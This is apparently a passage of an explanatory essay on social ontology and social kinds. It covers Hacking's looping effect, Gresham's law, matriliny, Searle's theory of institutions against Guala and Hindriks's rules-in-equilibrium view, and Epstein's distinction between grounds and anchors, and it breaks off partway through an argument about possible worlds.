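People can also change in response to the category itself. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and thought it marked a deep difference between the human and the natural sciences. A psychiatric diagnosis may change how a person behaves, whereas classifying quarks doesn't change how they behave. Hacking remarked in a 2013 review, quoted in *Concepts, Diagnosis and the History of Medicine*, that patients now tend to look up their diagnosis online, where they find a stereotype of how they ought to feel and behave.

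Laimann divides the loop into two phases. People first change in response to being classified, and experts then revise the classification because it no longer fits those people. Hacking's history of schizophrenia describes two rounds of this loop. When psychiatrists introduced the diagnosis, they emphasised flat emotions and treated hearing voices as a minor symptom. Patients could report voices without much worry, and about thirty years later, because so many had done so, psychiatrists made hearing voices a major criterion. Schizophrenia then became a diagnosis people wanted to avoid, so patients stopped reporting voices, and psychiatrists gave the symptom less weight again.

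This kind of feedback weakens prediction because a description that was accurate when psychiatrists wrote it becomes inaccurate, partly as a result of their writing it. But the feedback doesn't have to affect every property in a cluster equally. Tsou regards schizophrenia as a biological kind and points out that drugs that reduce dopamine activity relieve its psychotic symptoms. Patients' reports could change with the reputation of the diagnosis while their response to the drugs stayed the same.

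Hacking concluded that kinds which loop can't be natural kinds. His critics, including Khalidi and Rachel Cooper, reply that similar loops occur outside the human world. People classified some wolves as tame and bred from them, the animals grew tamer, and eventually people had to reclassify them as dogs. The category *dog* still supports many predictions. Hacking answered that dogs don't know how people classify them. But he also allowed that young children can take part in looping through their families without knowing this, so he can't make awareness essential.

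Boyd replies more generally that classifying people affects them only through ordinary causes, so social scientists can study its effects like any others. A historian's categories can't change people who are already dead, and for living people, he thinks it is up to the sceptic to show that looping undermines, for example, every generalisation about how unemployment affects wages.

Feedback can also make a category more predictive. Some sociologists have found, for example, that people labelled as criminals become more likely to commit further crimes. Mallon expects this stabilising feedback to be more common and more powerful than the destabilising kind. If he is right, looping will help prediction on the whole.

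Laimann warns that stabilising feedback can mislead researchers more badly than feedback that makes people stop fitting a category, because a category that people no longer fit has obviously failed. If people fit a category because others have treated them accordingly, the theory behind it looks correct even if it is false. Her main example, which John Stuart Mill discussed in *The Subjection of Women*, is a society that believes men and women naturally differ in character and so brings up boys and girls differently. They grow up to differ as expected, and scientists then cite the differences as evidence for the belief.

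Within that society, predictions based on sex may succeed for generations, but they become unreliable when someone applies them to a society that raises children differently. Laimann says the mistake arises because such categories often combine defining properties with a social position that people occupy because others recognise them as members. A researcher who notices only the defining properties will attribute the position's effects to them. She will then predict that the differences would remain if girls and boys had the same upbringing and opportunities, whereas a colleague who had identified the feedback would expect many of them to shrink.

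## Do generalisations about institutions hold across unrelated societies?

In Mill's example, predictions about men and women fail in a society that brings up its children differently. Many social scientists hope for generalisations that hold more widely. Economists have general theories of money, and anthropologists have general theories of kinship, which cover some societies that never had contact with one another. Studying one such society can teach us about another only if there is some reason for their institutions to be alike.

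### Kinds that spread by copying

In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Ruth Millikan (1999) divides real kinds into eternal and historical ones. Lithium-7 would be an eternal kind, since its samples are alike only because the same laws of nature apply to the same kind of atom everywhere. The members of a historical kind are alike because of causal links between them. Usually they are copies of one another or of a common model, or the same continuing environment shaped them all.

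One of Millikan's examples is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Similarly trained workers built every Valiant from the same plan with similar machines, so a mechanic who knew one could predict a lot about the next, including things nobody had planned. The fenders tended to rust if the owner had no garage, and the ball joints wore out early. Her *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"* compares this to photocopying, where someone can know why the copy looks like the original without knowing what is on either page.

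Institutions can spread by copying too. In *Social kinds*, Francesco Guala (2023) gives the example of driving on the right. In eighteenth-century Paris, carriages and horses kept to the left while pedestrians walked on the right. The revolutionaries decided that equality required everyone to use the same side, and chose the right. The French army adopted the rule and Napoleon spread it through continental Europe, although the change wasn't complete until the twentieth century, when people had cars. His army never reached Britain, where people still drive on the left.

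Guala uses this case to illustrate what the philosopher Marion Godman calls a reproductive lineage. Such a lineage needs a model, here the French rule. New members must arise through contact with the model or with earlier members, and this contact must cause them to resemble what came before. Finally, members other than the model must produce new members in the same way, as when one country copies the rule from another that got it from France.

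If every social kind worked like this, inferences would hold only within a lineage. Someone who knew which side the French drove on could make a good guess about a country that Napoleon had occupied, but not about one whose traffic rules had a separate origin. Godman similarly concludes in *Gender as a historical kind* that if genders are lineages of cultural copying, the people whom different gender systems classify as women do not all belong to one historical kind.

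### The No Miracles Argument

Institutions in unrelated societies often do the same job, and this might seem to be another reason to expect them to be alike. Guala sets out a sceptical argument against this idea, which he calls the No Miracles Argument against social kinds:

1. Social properties are functional: a thing has them because of what it does.
2. Functional properties are multiply realised, which means that very different things can have them.
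3. If very different things share a functional property, only a miracle would give them other properties in common.
4. So it would take a miracle for there to be any real social kinds.

Marriage seems to support the view that generalisations about institutions fail across unrelated societies. Marriages help people cooperate over property, children and affection, but some are polygamous, some are temporary and some are arranged by parents. Within one society, a man's being married may help to predict how long he will live. But if we know only that two people are married, and not which society they live in, we can infer little about how they live.

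Millikan defends something close to the third premise. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with strikingly similar motions but use entirely different bones and muscles. Natural selection can explain why they all swim this way, but that gives a biologist no reason to expect other similarities. She also answers the philosopher David Papineau's remark that every hot water heater has a thermostat, since the one in her childhood home was a tank over a coal furnace, with no thermostat. If people now refuse to call such a thing a water heater, the link between heaters and thermostats holds only by definition.

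Guala rejects the third premise because many institutions have several functions, and how an institution performs one affects how it can perform the others. Organisations that defend a territory usually collect taxes as well, since armies cost money. If institutions are rules for solving problems of coordination and cooperation, and those problems occur together, their solutions will tend to occur together too. Guala calls such institutions multi-functional kinds.

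Having several functions isn't enough, because people might reconcile them in countless ways. Guala therefore adds that some general facts about how people behave make certain combinations stable and others rare. This has to be checked case by case, and he offers one case from economics and one from anthropology.

### Why bad money drives out good

People use money both to buy things and to store value. According to Gresham's law, if two kinds of money have the same face value but one contains more valuable material, the less valuable kind tends to circulate more. The law is named after Thomas Gresham, a merchant who wrote to Elizabeth I in 1558 about the poor state of English coins.

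Suppose that coin A contains 10 grams of silver and coin B contains 9 grams, and that shopkeepers must accept each as one dollar. A customer with one of each who wants to buy a one-dollar loaf pays with B and keeps A, because A contains more silver. Other customers do the same, and soon hardly anyone sees an A coin in a shop. Dutu, Nosal and Rocheteau (2005), in *The Tale of Gresham's Law*, note that if the mint will also turn silver into B coins without charge, she can melt nine A coins and get ten B coins back, gaining a dollar.

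Guala attributes the law to a conflict between two functions of money. The coins are equally good for buying bread, but A is better for saving, so people trade with B and save A. He points out that most people would expect the more valuable money to be used more.

The law has many exceptions. Guala mentions that it can fail when more currency is flowing into a country than out of it, or when people are unsure whether a currency is legal tender. The economist George Selgin argues in *Gresham's Law* (2003) that it holds only where the authorities can punish people for refusing bad money at face value. After the California gold rush, private mints made gold coins that nobody had to accept, and the better coins prevailed. Dutu and colleagues think that the law can also operate when people can't tell the coins apart. In the 1390s the Duchess of Brabant had a mint make copies of the Count of Flanders's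 coins with slightly less metal, and the Count's monetary officer complained that simple people were accepting the copies as equal to the originals.

Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, conclude that Gresham's law doesn't deserve to be called a law, because it has so many exceptions and no convincing explanation. They point to places where good and bad money circulated together at market rates, such as greenback-era California, where the greenback, a paper currency, traded at a discount to gold. Selgin replies that the Californian authorities had refused to enforce the federal law requiring people to accept greenbacks at face value.

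Selgin's reply is convincing because the explanation of the law also predicts this exception. If a shopkeeper may value coin A at $1.11, the customer loses nothing by spending it, and the conflict between buying and saving disappears. An economist who knows this can predict much better when the law will hold than someone who knows only the slogan.

The historical record less clearly shows that the law holds across unrelated societies. Dutu and colleagues' cases run from ancient Athens, where copper coins displaced silver ones, to the United States, where silver quarters vanished after a cheaper version appeared in 1965. But American coinage draws heavily on European coinage, which draws heavily on Greek coinage. The better reason to expect the law to hold elsewhere is that its explanation doesn't depend on where a coinage came from. It requires only that people want to keep as much value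 as they can and that something makes them treat coins of unequal value as equal.

### Matrilineal kinship

Guala's second case avoids this difficulty because the societies seem to have developed the same institution separately. In a matrilineal society, people trace kinship through women. Matrilineal systems make up 20 to 25% of the kinship systems that anthropologists have recorded, and they are scattered across North America, Central Africa and the South Pacific.

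The record indicates that matriliny arose independently in different places and at different times. *Ancient DNA reveals a two-clanned matrilineal community in Neolithic China* (2025) likewise cites studies in which societies changed their kinship systems repeatedly, often in response to their environment or economy, without following a single sequence. Anthropologists once thought instead that matriliny was left over from an ancestral form of the family, which herding and plough farming had gradually displaced. If that were true, matriliny would be a historical kind.

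Matrilineal societies nevertheless tend to have other things in common. Many live by horticulture, with men and women dividing the work fairly equally. Husbands often move in with their wives' families (matrilocality), and divorce is common. Some of these societies also have uncle fatherhood, in which a mother's brother brings up her children in place of her husband.

Guala uses a model by the anthropologist Doug Jones to illustrate how these features could be connected. The model begins with a threat from outside. If husbands live with their wives' families, a household under attack can call on its own men and on the husbands' relatives. But families forbid marriage between their own members, so every husband is an outsider where he lives, and any land he owns is back in his birthplace. He keeps returning there to look after the land and control his sisters. He also grows close to his sisters'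 children, who will inherit the land. Many husbands eventually go home for good, which ends the marriage.

In this model, the best household arrangement for defence weakens marriages and gives uncles a reason to invest in their nephews and nieces. Guala suggests that matriliny is fairly uncommon because alliances, property and child-rearing are hard to balance in this way. However, his account doesn't explain the role of horticulture.

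The evidence on the direction of causation is mixed. In Jones's model, matrilocality causes matriliny. According to *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* (2020), changes in where couples lived did come before changes in descent among Austronesian societies, but among Bantu societies descent changed first. So societies may arrive at the same combination of residence and descent in different ways. Guala could accept this, since his account requires the combination to be stable once a society has it, but not to arise in the same order everywhere.

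A bigger worry is that the model assumes that politics is a male activity and that the strongest alliances are between men of the same family. Guala draws on four principles from a textbook by the anthropologist Robin Fox: women have the children, men impregnate the women, men usually exercise control, and close kin do not mate. The first two are biological, but Guala describes the others as rough social facts. Fox offers the principle about male control to describe most traditional societies, not to defend male control.

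A sceptic can object that this principle is itself a generalisation about unrelated societies, and so needs the kind of support that Guala is trying to provide. Even if the principle is true of most societies, it limits what Jones's model can predict. The model gives no reason to expect high divorce rates where women control the land and make the alliances.

### Does belonging to one species explain it?

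Millikan could reply that the similarities between these societies' institutions may be historical after all. The societies all consist of human beings, *Homo sapiens* is a historical kind, and people everywhere inherit similar desires from common ancestors. Millikan herself says that when social scientists generalise across radically different cultures, those cultures have mainly human psychology in common.

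Guala agrees that common descent explains why people everywhere face similar problems and respond to them in similar ways. But he denies that it explains why matriliny goes with fragile marriages. People in patrilineal societies are human too, so membership of the species can't explain how matrilineal and patrilineal societies differ. Knowing about common descent also wouldn't help a government predict how changing the rules of inheritance would affect divorce rates. The government would have to know how inheritance, residence and alliances affect one another.

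Part of this disagreement is about words. Millikan defines eternal kinds as those with no historical ground, so for her there can be no third type. If matriliny depends on inherited human psychology, she can call it historical. Guala is still right that researchers can use what they learn about one society to predict another even when neither copied its institutions from the other. But these predictions may not extend beyond our species. Millikan doubts that a single science of psychology could cover humans and Martians, and Gresham's law would presumably fail among Martians who had no interest in saving.

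### States that follow the same path

Other institutions may be too varied for even this much generalisation. Daniel Little (2008), in *Are there "social kinds"?*, argues that nothing about how states work is common to all of them, and that generalisations about them are weak and full of exceptions. He recommends realism about social mechanisms but not about social kinds, so he could accept Jones's mechanism and still deny that matriliny is a kind. But if the same mechanism produces the same cluster in many societies, it's hard to see what more a kind would need. States are harder to treat as a kind, because they come in almost every size from Liechtenstein to China, and their growth rates also vary continuously.

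Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, argue that following states over centuries can reveal divisions between them. "Homeorhesis" means "similar flow", and the members of a dynamic kind follow the same stable path even if their properties change. Such a path begins at a tipping point, after which a system becomes hard to divert.

One example is Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin's theory of agrarian states. As a state's population grows, farmers produce more than they need to survive. Governments and landowners take part of this surplus and invest some of it in roads and irrigation, which allows more growth. But armies, bureaucracies and the luxuries of the elite grow too, while the land can support only so many people. As the surplus shrinks, the state reaches a tipping point. Some states collapse, and the population settles at the level the land can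 support without a state. In others, elites fight over what they can extract from a declining population, sometimes for a long time, until growth resumes. Others conquer more land, which postpones the next crisis.

Two states that have just passed the tipping point may look almost identical even though one is on the way to collapse and the other to empire. An empire may also have little in common with what it was two centuries earlier. Membership of a dynamic kind therefore supports inferences about the range of conditions a thing is likely to reach later, rather than the usual inference from some of its present properties to the rest. For instance, a state whose factions are fighting each other is unlikely to start conquering its neighbours.

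It is hard to know which path a state is on. Serpico and Guala accept that researchers often recognise a tipping point only after the paths have diverged, and that political scientists routinely fail to predict revolutions. Until researchers can identify a state's path early, the theory will explain past outcomes better than it predicts future ones.

An anthropologist visiting a matrilineal society for the first time may need all three sorts of knowledge. If its customs share an origin with those of a neighbour she has studied, she can expect them to match in detail, perhaps down to the wedding songs. If the society has no such connection to any she knows, she has no reason to expect the same songs, but can still expect frequent divorce and attentive uncles, provided Jones's assumptions hold there. To predict whether the society will still be matrilineal in a century, she would have to find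 out how it is changing. If its people are taking up herding, for example, wives may increasingly move in with their husbands' families.

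## Do institutions exist by collective acceptance or as rules in equilibrium?

In explaining matriliny, Guala treats institutions as solutions to practical problems, which last because people do better by following them than by breaking them. Searle instead thinks people create institutions by jointly accepting that certain things have a certain status. Both explanations can seem right about the same institution, but they differ on what would make it collapse and how well its members must understand it.

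### Searle's theory

Searle starts from people's ability to share attitudes, which he calls collective intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way mental states such as beliefs and desires are about things. For example, a violinist in an orchestra plays her notes as part of *our* playing the symphony. Wolves that hunt in a pack do something similar, so this ability alone can't explain why people have institutions such as supreme courts and wolves don't.

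People can also give things functions. One person can use a stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench. The log works as a bench because of its shape and strength, but some things perform functions that their physical make-up doesn't equip them for. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people still accept that they are not supposed to cross it. The stones now have a status function, a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

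When a community regularly assigns a status, it is following a constitutive rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In football, for example, putting the ball in the net counts as scoring a goal. Searle contrasts these rules with regulative ones, such as the rule of etiquette that one should hold the knife in the right hand when cutting food. People could cut food without that rule, whereas scoring a goal is impossible without the rules of football. Constitutive rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and making a certain sort of promise counts as entering into a contract.

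A status matters because it changes what people may and must do. If a piece of land is mine, I may use it, I must pay the tax on it, and other people must respect my rights over it. Searle calls these rights and duties deontic powers, and thinks they give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he uses the talk he is giving as an example. He might have preferred to stay in bed that morning or go to a museum, but he had a reason to go to the talk because he had promised to speak.

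Searle suspects that no other animal has reasons of this kind, because they require language, or at least symbols. His dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown, because the score isn't one of the physical facts and the dog has no way of representing it.

In the same talk, Searle revises his theory to cover statuses that don't fit the "X counts as Y" formula. If a group gets into the habit of waiting for Sally before deciding anything, she becomes the boss even though the group has no rule about who counts as the boss. Creating a corporation doesn't give a new status to an existing building or group of people, and most money exists only as bank records rather than as physical objects. Searle now holds that people create and maintain all institutional facts through declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairman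 adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned." Declarations needn't be explicit, so the group represents Sally as the boss just by treating her as the boss.

### Convention and equilibrium

Many economists start from incentives instead. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. For example, each driver does best to drive on the same side as everyone else, so everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

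The philosopher David Lewis used cases like this to explain how people can have conventions without having agreed on them. Roughly, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if they conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform if the others do. All this must be common knowledge, like the beliefs attached to Mallon's social roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Drivers usually know which side to choose from what other drivers have done, so nobody has to declare anything.

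Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, argue that an account of institutions needs both rules and equilibria. Rules alone aren't enough because people ignore many of them. In 2010 ten French ministers proposed repealing a law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers, which nobody had tried to enforce for a long time. That law had been forgotten, but people also ignore rules they know. In many American states with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, many drivers go as fast as 75. Suppose the police fine everyone who goes faster than 75 and nobody who stays under 70. Drivers then have an incentive not to exceed 75, and the police have little reason to chase those who don't. The effective limit is therefore about 75 rather than the posted 65.

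Equilibria alone aren't enough for institutions either, because some animals have equilibria without institutions. Male speckled wood butterflies look for patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they mate. When a male enters a patch that another male occupies, the resident attacks, and the intruder nearly always leaves after a brief skirmish. Biologists model this as an equilibrium, and it looks very much like respect for property. But these butterflies couldn't switch to taking turns, because evolution has fixed how they respond. People can invent new arrangements, and Hindriks and Guala attribute this to their ability to use symbols to represent what each person is to do. On this view, institutions are rules in equilibrium, which means that people represent the rules to themselves and each has reason to follow them as long as the others do.

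### The grazing game

In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks illustrate the theory with an invented story about two real African peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka. The Nuer graze their cattle north of a river and the Dinka graze theirs to the south. Over the years the river dries up, leaving only a strip of sand that cattle can easily cross. The two peoples could now go to war over any piece of land.

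For each piece of land, both tribes must decide whether to graze it. In the table, the Nuer's payoff comes first.

| | Dinka graze | Dinka don't graze |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer don't graze | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both tribes graze, they fight, the worst result for everyone. If neither does, they avoid a fight but waste the grass. The best result is for one tribe to graze while the other stays away, and both ways of doing this are equilibria. But the tribes are in the same position, so neither has any reason to be the one that stays away.

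Suppose each tribe privately tosses a coin and grazes if it comes up heads. There are four equally likely results. The Nuer get 0 if both tribes graze, 2 if only the Nuer graze, 1 if only the Dinka graze, and 1 if neither tribe does. Their average is (0 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, and so is the Dinka's. Each tribe could have got the same amount by never grazing the land.

The two tribes do better if someone tosses a single coin in public and announces which of them is to graze. They then never fight and never waste the grass, and each gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5.

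The old river bed can replace the public coin. The Nuer graze a piece of land if it lies north of the river bed but not if it lies south, and the Dinka do the opposite. If half of the contested land lies on each side, both tribes again average 1.5.

Neither tribe can gain by abandoning this arrangement while the other keeps to it. On northern land, the Nuer get 2 by grazing and would get only 1 by holding back. The Dinka get 1 by staying away and would get 0 by grazing, because they would have to fight. On southern land, the positions are reversed. A tribe that grazed everywhere would get 2 on its own side and 0 on the other, for an average of 1. A tribe that grazed nowhere would also average 1.

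Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because people coordinate by making their actions depend on a signal from outside the original game. Traffic lights are another such signal. The arrangement can be stable even if it is unfair. If 80% of the contested land lay to the north, the Nuer would average a payoff of 1.8 and the Dinka 1.2, but the Dinka would still lose by trespassing.

The tribes could have used the weather or the day of the week as their signal. Guala and Hindriks think the river bed stands out because the river used to separate the herds, but they admit that game theory can't explain which signals people find salient. Explaining that requires history and psychology.

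Guala and Hindriks conclude that economists who call institutions rules and economists who call them equilibria are describing the same thing, from inside and outside respectively. An outside observer who watched the valley for a year would record a regularity, with Nuer cattle to the north and Dinka cattle to the south. A Nuer herder would think of the same arrangement as a rule about where to graze.

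### Deriving "X counts as Y"

The herders have followed only regulative rules so far, and they may not have a word for property. Guala and Hindriks now introduce one, "property*", with an asterisk to show that it means something much simpler than real property. Two sentences give its meaning:

- If a piece of land lies north of the river, it is the Nuer's property*.
- If a piece of land is the Nuer's property*, only the Nuer graze it.

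Guala and Hindriks call the first sentence a base rule, which states what it takes to have the status, and the second a status rule, which states what follows from having it. Together they form a constitutive rule of Searle's kind, in which land north of the river (X) counts as the Nuer's property* (Y) in this valley (C). But the two rules can be joined without the word "property*" to say that if a piece of land lies north of the river, only the Nuer graze it, which is what the herders were already doing. Guala and Hindriks infer that constitutive rules are regulative rules with a name added, and that the institution can exist without the name.

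Hindriks introduced the idea of a status rule in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, and he thinks Searle's formula needs it. In medieval Finland squirrel pelts counted as money, but a visitor would learn nothing from this unless she knew that money is a medium of exchange. Distinguishing status rules from base rules also helps explain how one institution can take different forms. In some places a person can come to own land just by being the first to claim it, while in others she has to go through a complicated legal procedure. Ownership can be much the same status in both places even though the base rules differ.

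Names for institutions are still useful because they save people from listing everything that a status involves. An owner may be able to dig, plough, harvest and sell her land as well as graze it. Driving on the left involves little more than one rule, which is probably why it has no common name, though Guala and Hindriks suggest "leftism".

Language can also help to start an institution. In a second version of the story, there was never a river, and the elders of the two tribes meet in the middle of the plain and announce that the Nuer will graze everything north of that point. Searle would call this a declaration that creates a new fact. Guala and Hindriks compare it to the public coin toss, because the announcement leads everyone to expect the same arrangement and so gives them reason to keep to it.

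### Searle's reply

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, to which Searle published a reply, uses a slightly different game in which the signal is who occupied the land first. Each player uses the land if she was first and leaves it alone if the other player was. Hindriks and Guala summarise these two strategies by saying that the first occupier has the right to exclusive use of the land.

Searle objects that the strategies are instructions about what to do, and no list of such instructions implies that somebody has a right. An owner's right to use her land isn't an instruction to use it, since she can leave it empty if she likes. Searle accuses Hindriks and Guala of assuming the rights they were supposed to derive. He also thinks that no better derivation is possible, because regulative rules govern behaviour that already exists, whereas constitutive rules add a new level of statuses, with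 rights and duties attached.

The accusation is fair to that summary, but it doesn't apply to the grazing version, where the status rule is that only the Nuer graze the land, with no mention of a right. But without rights, the derivation yields only property*, which Guala and Hindriks acknowledge is different from real property. Land can belong to the Nuer even if they let the grass grow or rent the land to an oil company.

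They get from property* to property by adding that the Nuer *may* graze the northern land and the Dinka *may not*. They treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so they only have to account for prohibitions, which they represent as a reduction in the payoff from doing what is forbidden. This is their answer to Searle's demand for rights and duties. If it works, the name "property" adds nothing to the rules. Otherwise, they have shown only that one can do without the name, and Searle's main objection remains unanswered.

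### Can incentives explain obligation?

Costs can change what people do. Suppose two people each get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A signal like the river bed can't help them cooperate, because each still does better by defecting, whatever the signal is.

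Now suppose there is a norm of cooperating with people who cooperate, and that breaking it lowers a person's payoff by 3. Someone who defects against a cooperator now gets 0 instead of 3, so she does better to cooperate and get 2. Mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium, although mutual defection is still one. Guala and Hindriks think this captures what is right in Searle's claim that institutions make new kinds of behaviour possible.

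The penalty might be guilt or other people's resentment rather than a fine. Guala and Hindriks don't commit to any theory of where obligation comes from, and suspect that it has several sources. In *Précis of Understanding Institutions*, Guala makes the more controversial assumption that only incentives motivate people to act, and that obligations and commitments don't motivate them independently.

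Searle thinks the equilibrium approach can't explain obligation. Legal penalties aside, my only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does. If promising worked the same way, I would have no reason to keep my promises in a society where most people broke most of theirs. But Searle thinks I would still be obliged to keep my promises, because I made them.

He does agree with Kant that if everybody broke all their promises, promising would cease to exist. So incentives and expectations may explain why the practice of promising exists, even if they don't explain why I should keep a promise that I could safely break. In *Searle and Menger on Money*, Tieffenbach finds a similar gap in the economist Carl Menger's explanation of the money system by individuals' pursuit of their own interests. Tieffenbach regards this explanation as a counterexample to Searle's claim that all institutions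 need collective intentionality, but also argues that Menger's reliance on self-interest prevents him from accounting for the rights and duties that institutions involve.

A cost can also exist without an obligation. Imagine a gang that smashes the windows of shopkeepers who don't pay it protection money, and a tax office that fines shopkeepers who don't pay their taxes. If the payments are equal and the fine equals the cost of the windows, the payoffs are identical, but the shopkeepers may well think they owe the tax and don't owe the gang anything.

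An equilibrium theorist can describe this difference by including people's beliefs about the rule. The shopkeepers may be more willing to pay tax because they think other people believe they ought to, and because they agree. Some would then pay even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. This account explains how obligations motivate people better than one that mentions only penalties. It explains why the shopkeepers think they have an obligation, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

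Searle's theory doesn't settle this either. If collective acceptance were enough to create a genuine obligation, then a society that accepted slavery would have given its slaves a reason to obey, which is hard to believe. Searle could answer that deontic powers give people reasons only when they recognise them, so a slave who rejects the institution has no such reason. But then someone who refuses to recognise a duty to keep his promises would seem to have no reason to keep them. Both theories explain how people come to treat one another as having rights and duties more convincingly than they explain when people really have them.

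### What people can get wrong

Searle holds that something can be money only if people represent it as money. Thomasson argued on similar grounds that a community can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for being money. Guala disagrees. He thinks an institution's nature depends on its function, not on what people think about it, so people may misunderstand what money is and may even classify things as money that aren't.

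Some traders might insist that only gold coins are money, yet pay one another with a merchant's written promises of gold, which circulate for years without anyone redeeming them. On Guala's view, these slips are money and the traders are mistaken. Searle could reply that the traders do accept the slips as money, because they treat them as money regardless of what they call them. This reply is reasonable, but it makes acceptance largely a matter of how people behave and what they expect from one another, which brings it close to the equilibrium view. Hindriks and Guala themselves suggest that collective acceptance may consist only of preferences, expectations and common knowledge.

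People can probably be wrong about their own institutions only up to a point. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks say imitation could sustain a convention even if nobody had ever put it into words. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, they require people to represent the rules in symbols, because otherwise the butterflies would also count as having institutions. If that requirement stands, the herders must have some idea of which land they are to graze. But they might think the border exists to honour their ancestors and never notice that it prevents fights.

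The equilibrium view also implies that belief alone can't keep an institution going. Guala repeats a saying that traffic lights are regulation in Milan, a suggestion in Rome and decoration in Naples. The Neapolitan drivers in the saying know that a red light means stop, but they don't follow the rule. Similarly, everyone in a country may agree that the government's new banknotes are money, but a baker who expects the miller to refuse them won't take them in payment for bread. Searle can reply that people who refuse the notes haven't really accepted them. He then needs to explain what makes people accept things in this fuller sense, and a large part of the explanation will be what they expect of one another.

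Searle doubts that private property could be an equilibrium, because its distribution is often massively unjust and many people don't benefit from respecting it. But an equilibrium requires only that nobody can do better by deviating alone, not that everyone benefits. Suppose most of the good land lies north of the old river bed, and every Dinka herder has come to believe the border is unfair. As long as the Nuer keep grazing north of it, a Dinka herder who crosses ends up in a fight and gets 0, while one who stays home gets 1.

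## What makes something a member of a social kind, and what sets the conditions?

A Nuer herder can find out whether to graze a pasture by checking which side of the old river bed it lies on. Finding out why the river bed matters takes some knowledge of how the tribes on either side came to rely on it. Brian Epstein argues that some theories of the social world look like rivals only because philosophers haven't separated these two questions. He introduced his way of separating them in *The Ant Trap* (2015), and critics have argued about it since.

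### A war crimes trial

Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines a judge trying Ratko Mladic at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Prosecutors say that Mladic is a war criminal because, among other atrocities, he ordered the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. His lawyers might reply that he gave no such order, or that he was a soldier following orders. These are claims about Mladic, but his lawyers might also dispute what makes someone a war criminal, for instance by claiming that nothing a soldier does under orders is a war crime.

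The judge has to decide what the conditions for being a war criminal are and whether Mladic meets them. Epstein also asks what made those the conditions.

The facts that make Mladic a war criminal, such as his having ordered a massacre during an armed conflict, are the *grounds*. A *frame principle* states what the grounds have to be. In simplified form, the frame principle for war criminals is:

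Necessarily, if a person commits certain acts during a war, her committing them grounds the fact that she is a war criminal.

The facts that put this principle in place are its *anchors*. They include treaties and statutes, as well as customs, earlier court decisions and administrative practices. Epstein thinks statutes are only part of what anchors the principle. He says the apparent truism that only acts performed in the context of a war can be war crimes is probably false, and that a judge would have to investigate customs and past cases to find out.

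*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* gives a more ordinary example. A speaker's talk counts as a conference paper partly because the organising committee selected her proposal. If she had given the same talk outside the building without being selected, it wouldn't have been part of the conference. The committee's selection is a ground, and whatever makes selection by a committee count in this way is an anchor.

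The separation is much older than Epstein's terms for it. His *Social Ontology* finds it in Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 work on the law of nature and nations. Pufendorf thought property "proceeds from" tacit agreement, and he discussed this separately from the conditions for owning something. In some societies a person who catches an animal on someone else's land owns it, while in others the landowner does. Tacit agreement could explain both rules.

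Searle's constitutive rules are roughly frame principles, and he proposes that collective acceptance anchors them. Epstein (2019), in *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks*, calls that proposal "certainly not adequate" because laws, for example, have many sorts of anchor.

### The dog park

Haslanger (2015), in *Theorizing with a Purpose*, uses Epstein's distinction to show that people can set a boundary without making what it marks social. In her example, a town's small-dog owners want their dogs to play without big dogs trampling them, so the local animal commission divides the dog park in two and bars dogs over 20 pounds from the "Little Dog" area.

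The commission's decision anchors the kind *little dog*, but a particular terrier is a little dog because of its weight. If the commission raised the limit to 25 pounds, more dogs would qualify without any change in their weight. An owner who believes that her 30-pound spaniel is under the limit is wrong. There is no scale at the park, so the commission might give tags to dogs that qualify. A tag would be evidence that a dog is under the limit but wouldn't make it so, and a puppy could outgrow the limit while still wearing its tag.

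Haslanger thinks that anchors and grounds can each be social or non-social, which gives four combinations.

| | Social grounds | Non-social grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Social anchors | Money, genders | Little dogs, metres |
| Non-social anchors | Promising, on a non-conventionalist view | Tigers, private property as Locke understood it |

Locke held that a person comes to own something by mixing her labour with it. If natural law rather than convention makes this so, then moral facts anchor property, meaning that they set the conditions for owning something.

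Haslanger is mainly interested in arguments about sex. A medical dictionary defines males as individuals that produce small, usually motile gametes. People may have social reasons for preferring this definition, but the condition itself is physical. Some sexologists have also counted a person's gender role, which makes the grounds partly social. People who say that sex is "socially constructed" may therefore mean that social facts determined how the sexes are defined, or that social facts about a person determine which sex she is.

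### The argument from possible worlds

Few of Epstein's critics object to distinguishing grounds from anchors in this intuitive way. They object to his claim that anchoring and grounding are two different relations. His argument for that claim concerns possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. It has four premises:

1. The anchors of *war criminal* help to explain, non-causally, why Mladic is a war criminal.
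2. There is a possible world in which Mladic is a war criminal although neither these anchors nor any substitutes for them exist.
3. The fact that Mladic is a war criminal is non-modal, which means that it isn't a fact about what is possible or about other worlds.
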